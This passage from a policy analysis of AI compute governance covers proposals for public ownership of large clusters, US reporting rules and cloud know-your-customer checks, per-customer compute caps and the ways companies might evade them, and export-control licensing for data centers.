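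At $47 billion, Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost about $640 billion, including their buildings and equipment. The true figure could be quite different, since chips lose value with age and vary in price, and the stock has grown a lot since then. Belfield thinks nationalizing the companies at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without full payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. The partnership he proposes would avoid most of that cost and opposition by buying new chips and letting companies share the profits. It would still have to find the money for the chips, and it would lose the advantage of having no investors to satisfy.

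### Power, theft and delay

Public ownership of the largest clusters would concentrate control of a very powerful technology. Belfield points out that control was already concentrated in 2024, when only four or five large companies and their partners could work at the frontier, but his proposed partnership might reduce the number of projects from about four to one. He wants Congress and the courts to supervise the partnership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that an international project would constrain individual countries more than a US-only one would, and so reduce the risk of a dictatorship that relies on AI. This effect would be modest if allies could only advise Washington, which is the role Belfield expects them to have.

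*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organization that would hold most frontier computing in a few secure facilities. If it abused its power, states could stop it through measures ranging from collective off switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state. These measures are a stronger check than consultation, but a state could also use them to threaten the facility in an unrelated dispute. The 1946 plan spread plants across countries, whereas MAGIC would put its computing in one place and Belfield's proposal would put all of its computing in the United States. A host government that seized the site could end up with the world's best AI cluster.

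A single site would also be an obvious target for spies. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that secrecy is possible, since the Manhattan Project hid the nature of its work while employing about 130,000 people. Belfield cites the same project as a warning, because many people, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, spied on it for the Soviet Union. Guards can protect one site more thoroughly than twenty, but a thief who gets in may be able to steal everything.

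Companies may need government help with security in any case. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites research from RAND, an American policy institute, which found that preventing theft by determined states might be impossible without such help. But a government could also provide it to a licensed private site.

Belfield expects strict security to hurt recruitment and slow research, since it would mean cramped, windowless rooms, bans on personal devices and intrusive background checks. His main model for the partnership, the F-35 fighter program, is notorious for delays and cost overruns. His plan would reduce the risk of slow public service by letting licensed companies run the finished models, but those companies would still have to wait for the partnership to train the next one.

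International laboratories have worked in other fields, and supporters of one for AI often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier concluded from CERN's history that the idea was unlikely to work, partly because CERN grew out of unusual conditions. Belfield adds that particle physics has far less military value than frontier AI, which makes it easier for rivals to share.

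### MIRI's choice: private ownership under inspection

MIRI's 2025 draft treaty does not require governments to own any chips. According to notes on the If Anyone Builds It website, which carries the draft, large data centers can stay where they are and remain private if their own government and an international agency monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but could keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

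MIRI has less need for a public laboratory because its draft agreement prohibits large-scale training for everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues say the agreement would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. MAGIC and Belfield's partnership are both meant to train new models, which requires deciding whom to trust with that work.

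Leaving ownership unchanged makes MIRI's plan cheaper to start and removes one of the Soviet Union's objections to the Baruch Plan. But it also requires inspectors to catch forbidden work inside lawful facilities, a task Barnard and colleagues considered hopeless for nuclear plants. The choice between licensing and public ownership therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can reliably tell what AI chips are doing. If they can, public ownership adds much expense and political difficulty for a fairly small gain in safety. Otherwise, public ownership would help only if an international body owned nearly all the large clusters, the version governments would be least willing to accept.

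### Public computing programs

Several governments already pay for large computers, but these programs add capacity without stopping companies from building their own. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that public supercomputers have existed since the early 1960s and mainly serve academic and military users. Most were not designed for training AI models, and private clusters and commercial clouds have powered most of the recent boom in generative AI.

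Newer programs are aimed at AI. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing. In February 2025, the European Commission announced its plan for AI gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) suggests that European and other mid-sized powers pool their computing to develop frontier models. It finds that their existing and planned capacity is probably enough for the next few years, but keeping up afterward would require much more investment.

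None of these programs would give a public body exclusive rights. A gigafactory would far exceed MIRI's limit, so it would need a license as a private site would, unless the law exempted public operators.

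## 2023 to 2026: US reporting rules for large clusters and cloud customers

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden issued on October 30, 2023, included a duty to report large AI clusters. This is the closest the United States has come to a register of such clusters on its own territory. The Commerce Department sent AI developers one mandatory survey under the order, then proposed two sets of rules, one for cloud providers and one for developers and cluster owners. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before either set was final. Neither the order nor the proposed rules would have required anyone to get permission for a cluster or a training run.

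### The thresholds in Executive Order 14110

The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose two reporting duties. Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, highly capable general-purpose models had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft and attack, and how the models did in tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

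Unlike the data center license in Microsoft's 2023 plan, the cluster duty applied whatever the owner used the chips for.

Until the department wrote its own definitions, the order used these thresholds:

- A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
- A cluster counted if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, and if its machines were in a single data center and connected by links of over 100 gigabits per second.

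An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so about 100,000 of them would reach the cluster threshold. The order didn't say which precision to use, and with 8-bit numbers 50,000 would be enough. The owner of 70,000 H100s could therefore have argued, using the 16-bit figure, that the reporting duty did not apply.

Both thresholds were high for their time. Even the largest site of August 2024 had fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Colossus 2 is now nearly 15 times the cluster threshold and could do the same work in about 19 hours.

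Even so, the cluster threshold would be a very loose concentration limit, more than 6,000 times the one in MIRI's draft treaty.

### January 2024: checks on foreign cloud customers

The first proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. The bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, combined two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, issued on January 19, 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators catch up. Executive Order 14110 added requirements concerning AI training and foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

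The proposal covered American companies that offer computing power for customers to run their own software, even as a free trial. It also covered their American resellers, but not their foreign subsidiaries.

Each provider would have had to write and follow a know-your-customer program. For every customer, it would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised substantial control over it.

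American customers would have to give the same details, but the provider would not have to verify them unless a foreign owner joined the account or someone resold part of it to a foreigner. Foreign customers could therefore get around the rule by posing as Americans. The bureau asked for comments on whether the listed details would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

If a provider couldn't verify a customer, its program would have to specify when it would refuse the account, monitor it or close it. The provider would have to keep its records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify to the department every year that its program was up to date. Foreign resellers would need programs that met the same standard. If evidence showed that a reseller had no working program, the American provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

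Under the second part of the proposal, a provider would have to report to the department when it knew that a foreign customer was using its service to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The report would contain the customer's identifying details and the fact that the training run existed. "Knowledge" included awareness that such training was highly probable, so a provider could not protect itself by avoiding the facts. Resellers would report their own customers' runs to the provider, which would pass the reports on.

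The third part would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit cloud accounts, or attach conditions to them, for a particular foreign person or for people in a foreign country that was a significant source of cyberattacks. The Secretary would first have to investigate and consult other departments, and the restriction would take effect 30 days after publication. This resembles revocation, but it applies to the customer's account rather than the data center, and it requires a record of malicious cyber activity, so training a very large model would not be sufficient grounds.

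### What commenters objected to

The department had already asked for input on the 2021 order and received 21 comments. The comments predate the AI provisions, but their main objections also apply to any customer check in a licensing regime.

Most commenters worried about cost. In response, the bureau let each provider design a program suited to its services and risks, and allowed exemptions for providers that followed good security practices against abuse. It also dropped the idea of verifying national identification numbers, which it considered unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

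The bureau's estimates for checking new accounts, updating the program and certifying it add up to roughly $10,000 to $82,000 a year for each company. They assume a company opens 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that need checking, and that each check takes about 20 minutes. A large provider might well open many more, which would raise its costs, but they would still be very small compared with the price of a large cluster.

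Some commenters wanted any rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The bureau answered that the data it wanted was either not protected or fell under an exemption. Others warned that the threat of account restrictions would drive foreign customers to cloud companies outside the United States. The bureau answered that, before imposing a restriction, the Secretary would have to consider whether it put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage, but that review would do little to keep customers who left because of the threat alone.

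Some commenters thought the checks would fail because skilled attackers would get around them. This objection is strong for checks meant to stop hackers, who need only a few servers and can discard a false identity after a week. It is weaker for frontier training, because a customer who rents 100,000 chips for several weeks pays tens of millions of dollars and usually negotiates a contract with the provider. The more realistic danger there is a shell company with genuine documents, which is why the ownership check matters.

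The AI trigger was also vague. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the definition could capture every sufficiently large model, and the department had left the technical parameters for later. The definition covered any model that could aid activities such as social engineering, finding software flaws or generating disinformation, as most good chatbots could. In practice, the numerical threshold would have determined which models were covered. The order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations on a cluster above the reporting threshold, and the bureau wanted to update it by notice because the technology was changing quickly.

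### September 2024: quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners

The second proposal would have changed the domestic register by replacing a single survey with regular reports and covering all owners of large clusters. According to the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the bureau had sent the mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models the order covered. A cluster owner that did not develop such models would not have received it.

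It applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. They would have to report if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, if they were acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, or if they planned to do either within six months.

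The schedule was as follows:

- On April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, the company would email the bureau a notification of its activities, including those planned for the next six months. A notification due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.
- The bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- If a notification or an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer requests for clarification, unless the bureau granted more time.
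- A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The questions would cover training activities, ownership of the weights, security, test results and other matters of safety or national security. These topics all concern models. The list omits the location and computing power of a cluster, which the order had specifically required, although the bureau could also ask about other topics.

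The bureau's proposed rule raised the network speed threshold in the cluster definition from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in a single data center. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would have fallen outside the order's reporting duty, but they might have counted as one cluster under the proposed rule if the link between them was fast enough and qualified as "data center networking".

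The proposal also counted machines together if they were connected through other machines. An owner therefore could not claim that two halves of a cluster were separate because no cable ran directly between them. But the proposal did not explain how to measure a connection made of many slower links in parallel, so an owner might have been able to split a cluster for reporting purposes while keeping it useful for training.

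The rule counted computing speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero when the data has a suitable pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this allows. Without this exclusion, the same chip could count for twice as much if its data sheet listed the higher speed.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The information would be confidential under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information from companies to keep American industry able to support national defense.

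Because the rule rested on that law, the bureau justified it on defense grounds. The government wanted to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable and secure enough for military suppliers to use, and what an adversary might do with similar ones. The bureau did not present the reports as a step toward approving training runs. It asked for comments on how often companies should report, how to store the sensitive data and where to set the thresholds.

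### California's SB 1047

In the same month, California came close to requiring cluster operators to check their customers. Senate Bill 1047 defined a cluster much as the federal order did, by a capacity of 10^20 operations per second and links of over 100 gigabits per second. Its rules for operators would have applied when a customer used enough computing to train a "covered" model, which initially meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

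The operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it wanted the computing for, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat the check each time the customer came back for that much computing. It would also have had to keep records for seven years, give them to the state attorney general on request, and be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

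Two of these duties went further than the federal proposals. The checks applied to American customers as well as foreign ones, and the shutdown capability would have let the operator stop a run in practice. But the bill did not require the operator or the customer to get the state's permission first.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. His objection was to the bill's choice of models and had little to do with customer checks. Still, SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, left out the duties for cluster operators.

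### What the rescission ended

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from developers and cluster owners, which the September proposal was meant to carry out. It also removed the basis that the January proposal cited for requiring reports on foreign training runs and checks by foreign resellers.

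Other parts did not depend on Biden's order. The identity checks for direct customers and the power to restrict accounts come from a 2021 order that Trump had issued and did not revoke. The Defense Production Act is a statute, so revoking an executive order could not repeal it. A president could use it to order a new survey of cluster owners as long as Congress keeps the relevant section in force. According to the Federal Register notice, that section also allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises, although the bureau proposed only written reports.

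The department had finalized neither proposal when the order was revoked. It is less clear whether it has formally withdrawn them, but proposed rules are not binding. Lawmakers were still treating cloud reporting as a gap in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would allow cloud providers to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Such a bill would have little point if providers already had to report large foreign training runs.

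### The Remote Access Security Act

Another bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would go beyond reporting by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access. American export controls were written for goods that cross a border, but a foreign company that rents a chip over the internet never takes delivery of it. Under the bill, foreign entities would need an export license to use controlled technology through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

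The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August, according to PolicySoup's tracking page of the same name. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

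Meanwhile, a Commerce Department regulation overlaps with part of the bill. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips for data centers that they know will provide significant remote computing to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Neither the bill nor the regulation would stop an American company from gathering a million chips in Tennessee and training any model it chose on them.

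### Reporting without a license

Although a reporting duty could not have stopped anything, it would have given the government a register to compare with other evidence. A large site that appeared in satellite images but not in the register would have been an obvious one to ask about. The government would also have learned how many companies a license requirement would affect, and how well its definition of a cluster worked, before anything important depended on it.

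The reports would be hard to check, however, because each company would describe its own activities and the proposed rule did not provide for site visits. If a developer rented a cluster, the developer would report the training run and the owner would report the cluster. The owner would have no routine duty to report what an American customer was doing there, though it might have had one under Microsoft's plan. If the developer did not report a training run, the owner's notification would not necessarily reveal it. Under the Defense Production Act, willfully ignoring a demand for these reports is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a company that can afford a large cluster, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the threat of prison for its executives.

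The quarterly schedule has also become too slow. In 2024 the biggest clusters took weeks to finish a run of 10^26 operations, and companies planned such runs long in advance. A company with a cluster the size of Colossus 2 could now decide on such a run on April 16, finish it within days and truthfully report it on July 15. Requiring notice before each run would solve this, but would produce many more reports unless the government also raised the training threshold.

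Even if a company reported promptly and honestly, it would still decide for itself whether to start a training run. Suppose a developer notifies the bureau in April that it will start a very large run in June, and its answers to the bureau's questions in May show that its previous model could help people make biological weapons. The bureau could ask more questions and warn the rest of the government, but the proposed rule gave it no power to delay the run. If the run required a license, the developer would have to wait for an answer before starting.

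## 2023 to 2026: limits on how much computing a cloud provider may give each customer

Even if a data center is licensed, a tenant could rent enough of it to train a forbidden model. Suppose the concentration limit is 1,000 AI chips and a cloud provider has a license for a site with 100,000. A customer who rents 20,000 of them has a cluster 20 times the limit without ever applying for a license. A per-customer cap prevents this by limiting how much computing a provider may supply to a customer without its own license.

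No country limits how much computing cloud providers may supply to domestic customers. The idea of a cap grew out of proposals for know-your-customer (KYC) checks, many of them by the policy researchers Lennart Heim and Janet Egan. Under these proposals, cloud providers would identify their largest customers and report risky ones. A cap would also limit how much computing each customer could use. The closest existing law is a US export rule from November 2026, which covers only customers from certain countries.

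### From identity check to suspension

The provider first has to find out who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) borrows this step from banking. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of directors. It would also identify the owners, using the 25% or substantial-control test that the Commerce Department later proposed, and check this information against government registers. The customer would explain in general terms what it wants the computing for. Egan and Heim add that such checks could keep an AI system from renting computing for itself, because every customer would have to be a real legal entity.

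Egan and Heim would check American customers as well as foreign ones, but only those using enough computing to train a frontier model.

The next step is to cap how much computing each customer can use. In Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer who reaches the threshold has to pass an identity check and can then usually continue. Under a cap, the customer has to stop at the threshold unless they can show a license.

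The provider then measures how much computing each customer uses. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they already know how many chips each customer had and for how long. The provider multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's speed to get the largest number of operations the customer could have performed. It then adds up the totals for all accounts with the same owner, including, if it can, whatever that owner rents from other providers.

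Egan and Heim suggest warning customers when they reach, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached 100% without completing the identity check would lose access. A provider enforcing a cap could send the same warnings and suspend any customer who reached 100% without a license.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for cloud providers. As securers they protect models and data from theft, as record keepers they log who used how much computing, as verifiers they check what customers tell them, and as enforcers they withhold computing from customers who break the rules. The paper rates record keeping and account suspension as highly feasible because providers already do both. Ordinary security measures can stop opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not hackers working for a government.

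The ability to suspend access is an advantage of renting out chips over selling them. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the Commerce Department that a government cannot change how a buyer uses a chip after export, whereas a cloud provider can restrict or end access at any stage. Suspension prevents further computing but doesn't recover a model that the customer has already downloaded, so the early warnings may matter more than the final cut-off.

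Heim and colleagues mention steps the provider could take short of cutting off everything at once, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of chips. If a company runs a public service and a suspicious training job from the same account, the provider could reduce the account to its quota and leave the service partly running. Heim and colleagues would also give customers a way to appeal and correct violations. The US government would probably need new legislation for such a scheme, because its existing powers over domestic customers mostly concern information.

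### A worked example

A cap of 10^24 FLOP in any 30 days would let a customer rent about 386 chips for the whole period, if each chip performs 10^15 FLOP/s and the regulator assumes that every chip runs at full speed. That is roughly the speed of an H100 working on 16-bit numbers. One such chip could perform 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds).

Real jobs run slower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Heim and Egan assume 40% utilization in their estimates, meaning the chips achieve 40% of their theoretical speed. At that rate, the customer could rent about 965 chips without exceeding the cap.

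Each assumption has a drawback. If the regulator allows 965 chips, a skilled customer who reaches 60% utilization can perform about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, exceeding the cap. A limit of 386 chips would give a typical customer only 40% of the computing that the cap permits.

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to estimate how much computing a customer uses. A theoretical estimate needs little more than billing records. An empirical estimate, which uses counters on the chips, memory traffic or power consumption, would be more accurate, but it requires more data about the customer's work, and the customer can distort some of that data by running the job less efficiently. A regulator could assume by default that the chips run at full speed and offer a larger allowance to customers who agree to measurement.

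The cap must also specify the numerical precision at which computing speed is measured. If the regulator used the H100's 8-bit speed, the allowance would fall from 386 chips to 193.

Renting 965 chips for 30 days would cost about $3.5 million at $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used in 2023. A startup or a well-funded university laboratory could spend that much. Heim and Egan estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $350 million, which only a few companies could afford.

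The argument that KYC checks would be cheap depends on a high threshold. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less computing than the threshold or far more, with few close to it. That is plausible at 10^26 FLOP but much less so at 10^24. Renting 16 H100-equivalents, MIRI's proposed limit, would cost about $58,000 a month, and many ordinary businesses would reach that limit. Broad coverage can be expensive, as in banking, where American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

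### Limiting chips, operations or connections

A cap on operations over a period is close to what regulators care about, because they usually define a large training run by its total FLOP. But it allows customers to use very large clusters for short times. At 40% utilization, a customer could rent about 29,000 chips for one day and stay within 10^24 FLOP. The provider would then have to cut off access on time, because a one-day delay would double the customer's total, compared with adding only about 3% if the customer had rented 965 chips.

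A cap on how many chips a customer can hold at once avoids this problem, since the provider doesn't allocate more than the permitted number. It is also easier to check. But it blocks harmless work that needs many chips briefly, such as a one-day scientific simulation.

Both caps let a customer accumulate computation over several years. A customer limited to 10^24 FLOP every 30 days could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is enough to train a substantial model, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 41 years.

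Heim and colleagues recommend tracking both the rate and the total of a customer's computing, because a customer can train part of a model with one provider and then move it to another. Suppose a customer rents 2,890 chips for ten days from each of three providers in turn. Each provider counts slightly less than 10^24 FLOP, but the customer performs almost three times that in a month. No provider can see the customer's total, but each can see that the customer is renting three times as many chips as it could run all month within the cap.

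A third option is to limit how many chips a customer may connect with the fast links that large training runs need. Heim and Egan point out that a company using its chips only to answer users' questions needs such links just within small groups of chips. It could therefore rent thousands of chips in separate groups without having a large training cluster.

This option fits the purpose of a concentration limit best, and it does less harm to AI services. But it is also the most vulnerable to training methods that tolerate slow connections. A regulator worried about those methods could set a low limit on connected chips and a higher one on each customer's total.

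### Several providers and hidden owners

Even a cautious cap fails if each provider applies it separately. Three providers could each rent the same customer 386 chips, the number allowed if chips are assumed to run at full speed. At 40% utilization, the 1,158 chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, so the customer would exceed the cap even though each provider had obeyed it. At full speed, they would perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Providers therefore need a shared record of what each customer rents.

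US antitrust law limits how competitors can share customer lists. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance on what cloud providers may share, and saw a hopeful precedent in the antitrust authorities' statement that well-designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to be a problem. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

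Heim and Egan would use this method for customers approaching the threshold, which would miss a customer that spreads its work across many providers. Such a customer could buy 40% of the cap from each of ten providers, four times the permitted total, without reaching the 50% warning at any of them. To catch it, the ledger would have to include much smaller customers. Alternatively, each provider could report to a government body that adds up the figures. This would keep customer lists away from competitors but give the government a detailed picture of the market.

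Heim and colleagues thought that splitting a frontier training run among cloud providers would be hard in practice. If the threshold is slightly above the computing used for current models, and the next generation needs about ten times as much, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten large providers without any of them noticing. This is a good argument for a cap near the frontier, but not for one at 10^24 FLOP, because far more companies can rent out a few hundred chips.

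The ledger also depends on recognizing the same customer under different names. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress later made a crime. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did attempts at evasion. A computing cap would probably need serious penalties for providers and a ban on splitting rentals to stay under the limit.

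Ownership rules can miss companies that work together, even when everyone reports their ownership truthfully. If five AI companies each own 20% of a joint venture, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, so unless one exercises substantial control, the venture looks like an independent customer and gets a sixth quota. The regulator would need a way to treat companies working on the same model as one customer, whatever their shareholdings.

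Resellers pose a similar problem, because what looks to the provider like one large account may be dozens of customers, and one customer may be buying through several resellers. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate who rents from their customers where relevant. A workable default would be to count all the computing a reseller buys against its own quota unless it identifies the companies using it. An honest reseller would then have a strong reason to check its customers, since it would otherwise use up its quota.

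### Providers that develop their own AI

A per-customer cap works best when the provider has no stake in what the customer trains, but providers often have one. Google, for example, trains models in its own data centers, so no outside provider meters its use. Heim and colleagues would count such internal use as if it came from a customer, so a company could not avoid the rules by training models in-house, though it would still be reporting on itself.

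Close partnerships weaken the check too. Heim and colleagues cite Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, where both sides gain financially from rapid progress and could have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. The Federal Trade Commission, a US antitrust authority, opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024, although its concern was competition.

A provider can also have a reason to be too strict with a customer that competes with it. If SpaceXAI had to enforce a cap at the first Colossus site, which it agreed to rent to Anthropic, it could gain by reporting Anthropic quickly and its own researchers slowly.

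Heim and colleagues suggest outside scrutiny, rewards or protection for whistleblowers, and rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers. For companies that own their chips, they think the regulator may need to inspect directly. They also raise the possibility of licensing providers. Accurate metering could be one condition of a facility's license, so a company that hid its own training run would risk the whole site's license. For the biggest developers, the cap would depend more on whether inspectors could verify the meter than on know-your-customer checks.

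### Constitutional and privacy objections

Requiring cloud providers to monitor their customers for the government raises constitutional questions in the United States. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, considers the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

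Private companies can generally search their own systems without violating the Fourth Amendment. But if a company searches mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. Several appeals courts have allowed internet companies to scan for images of child sexual abuse because the companies chose to do so, and the law required them only to report what they found. Lu thinks an order to look inside customers' training jobs would be harder to defend, since cloud providers don't normally do this for their own purposes.

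Fourth Amendment protection also depends on the kind of data. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect the phone numbers a person dials, because the caller gives them to the phone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased computing and usage logs the same way, but distinguishes encrypted data, comparing encryption to locking a container, which shows that the owner expects privacy. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues instead that encryption is more like writing in code or a foreign language, which has not traditionally created a right to privacy. Courts have not settled the question for data stored in the cloud.

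Under the First Amendment, the government can usually require companies to disclose plain facts if the burden is reasonable. A report that a customer used 965 chips for 30 days would probably qualify. Reporting whether the customer's model could help hackers requires judgment, so courts might review that requirement more strictly.

Lu objects most strongly to forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption. Apple made a similar argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never fully resolved the issue.

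A provider can meter computing use without reading customer data. Heim and Egan's scheme uses chip-hours, the type of chip and how the chips are connected, all of which the provider knows from the order and the bill. Lu accepts this distinction and recommends limiting monitoring to objective usage metrics and transaction records. A cap on chips or theoretical FLOP therefore avoids most of her objections. A cap that relied on detailed measurements from inside the machines might not, because not every provider already collects them and some could reveal details of the customer's work.

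A cap raises legal problems once it has exceptions. If it covered training but not inference, for instance, the provider would have to find out which of the two a customer was doing. Lu acknowledges that the less regulators learn, the less useful the monitoring may be. A cap based only on the number of chips would apply equally to a dangerous model and a harmless one of the same size.

Metering also leaves the privacy problem of identity checks unsolved. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and identification numbers of a company's owners. Most of this doesn't need to be in a shared ledger, because providers could match customers by a tax number or a similar identifier and keep the personal details in their own files.

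### The US export rule of November 2026

The November 2026 export rule on remote access to chips sets a threshold much like a customer cap. According to Morrison Foerster, the license requirement applies when a data center provides Chinese and other covered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100's score is about 16,000, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The score is about the same for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which removes the ambiguity in the cluster threshold of Executive Order 14110.

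The rule classifies customers by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It adds up computing across data centers whose networks let them work as a unit. It also applies when someone later changes how a data center uses its chips, even if that person took no part in the original sale.

But the threshold applies to a data center or a group of linked ones, not to each customer's total. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked sites would apparently stay below it, despite having 7,000 in total. The rule also counts only capacity, not how long it is used, so a customer could use 700 chips indefinitely. The license requirement covers the supply of chips to the data center, so the government can restrict the provider's hardware but has no direct way to cut off a customer's account.

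Data centers that already provided this much computing to the affected companies have 90 days to get a license. Those that continue without one after February 17, 2027 risk losing access to future exports. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary from December 5, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

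If that count is right, a threshold on remote computing can change large contracts within weeks, at least when the provider's supply of chips is at stake. The count is weaker evidence that providers can catch a customer who hides its parent company, since those contracts presumably involved customers whose origin was known. Some of the delayed business may resume under license. In 2023 Heim and Egan advised against restricting whole countries at that stage, warning that customers would move to less regulated providers or that China would put more effort into its own chips. The SemiAnalysis figure for business at risk doesn't show where those customers will go.

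## 2024 to 2026: export rules that exempt approved data centers

US rules on exporting AI chips are the closest legal precedent for a concentration limit with licensed exceptions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but let data center operators exceed the limit if they met security standards and accepted audits. It withdrew the scheme in May, just before companies had to start complying, and has since approved large shipments deal by deal.

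### Approving a data center in advance

By late 2023, exporters needed a license to send advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries, including the Gulf states. On October 2, 2024, the bureau that administers US export controls announced the Data Center Validated End User program in the Federal Register (2024). Under the program, the government would check a data center once, and suppliers could then ship chips to it without applying for a license each time. Data centers in China and other countries under US arms embargoes were not eligible.

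An applicant had to disclose a lot about its business:

- **Customers:** a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from sharing it, and an estimate of how much computing each type of use would need.
- **Ownership:** its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any ties to governments, armed forces or organizations under US trade restrictions.
- **Security:** its guards and access rules, its plans for cybersecurity, staff vetting and incidents, its network design, and how it would keep Chinese equipment out of the building.

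A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments would review the application. The host government also had to assure the U.S. government that the chips would be used safely and securely. The committee could attach conditions suited to the site to its approval, such as a cap on the computing supplied to certain customers.

The operator had to agree to visits by US officials. Every six months, it would have had to report its stock of chips, when they arrived, how it was using them, and what each customer was doing with its share. The bureau could change, suspend or revoke the approval. For large clusters in the United States, the bureau's proposal would have required quarterly reports but no visits.

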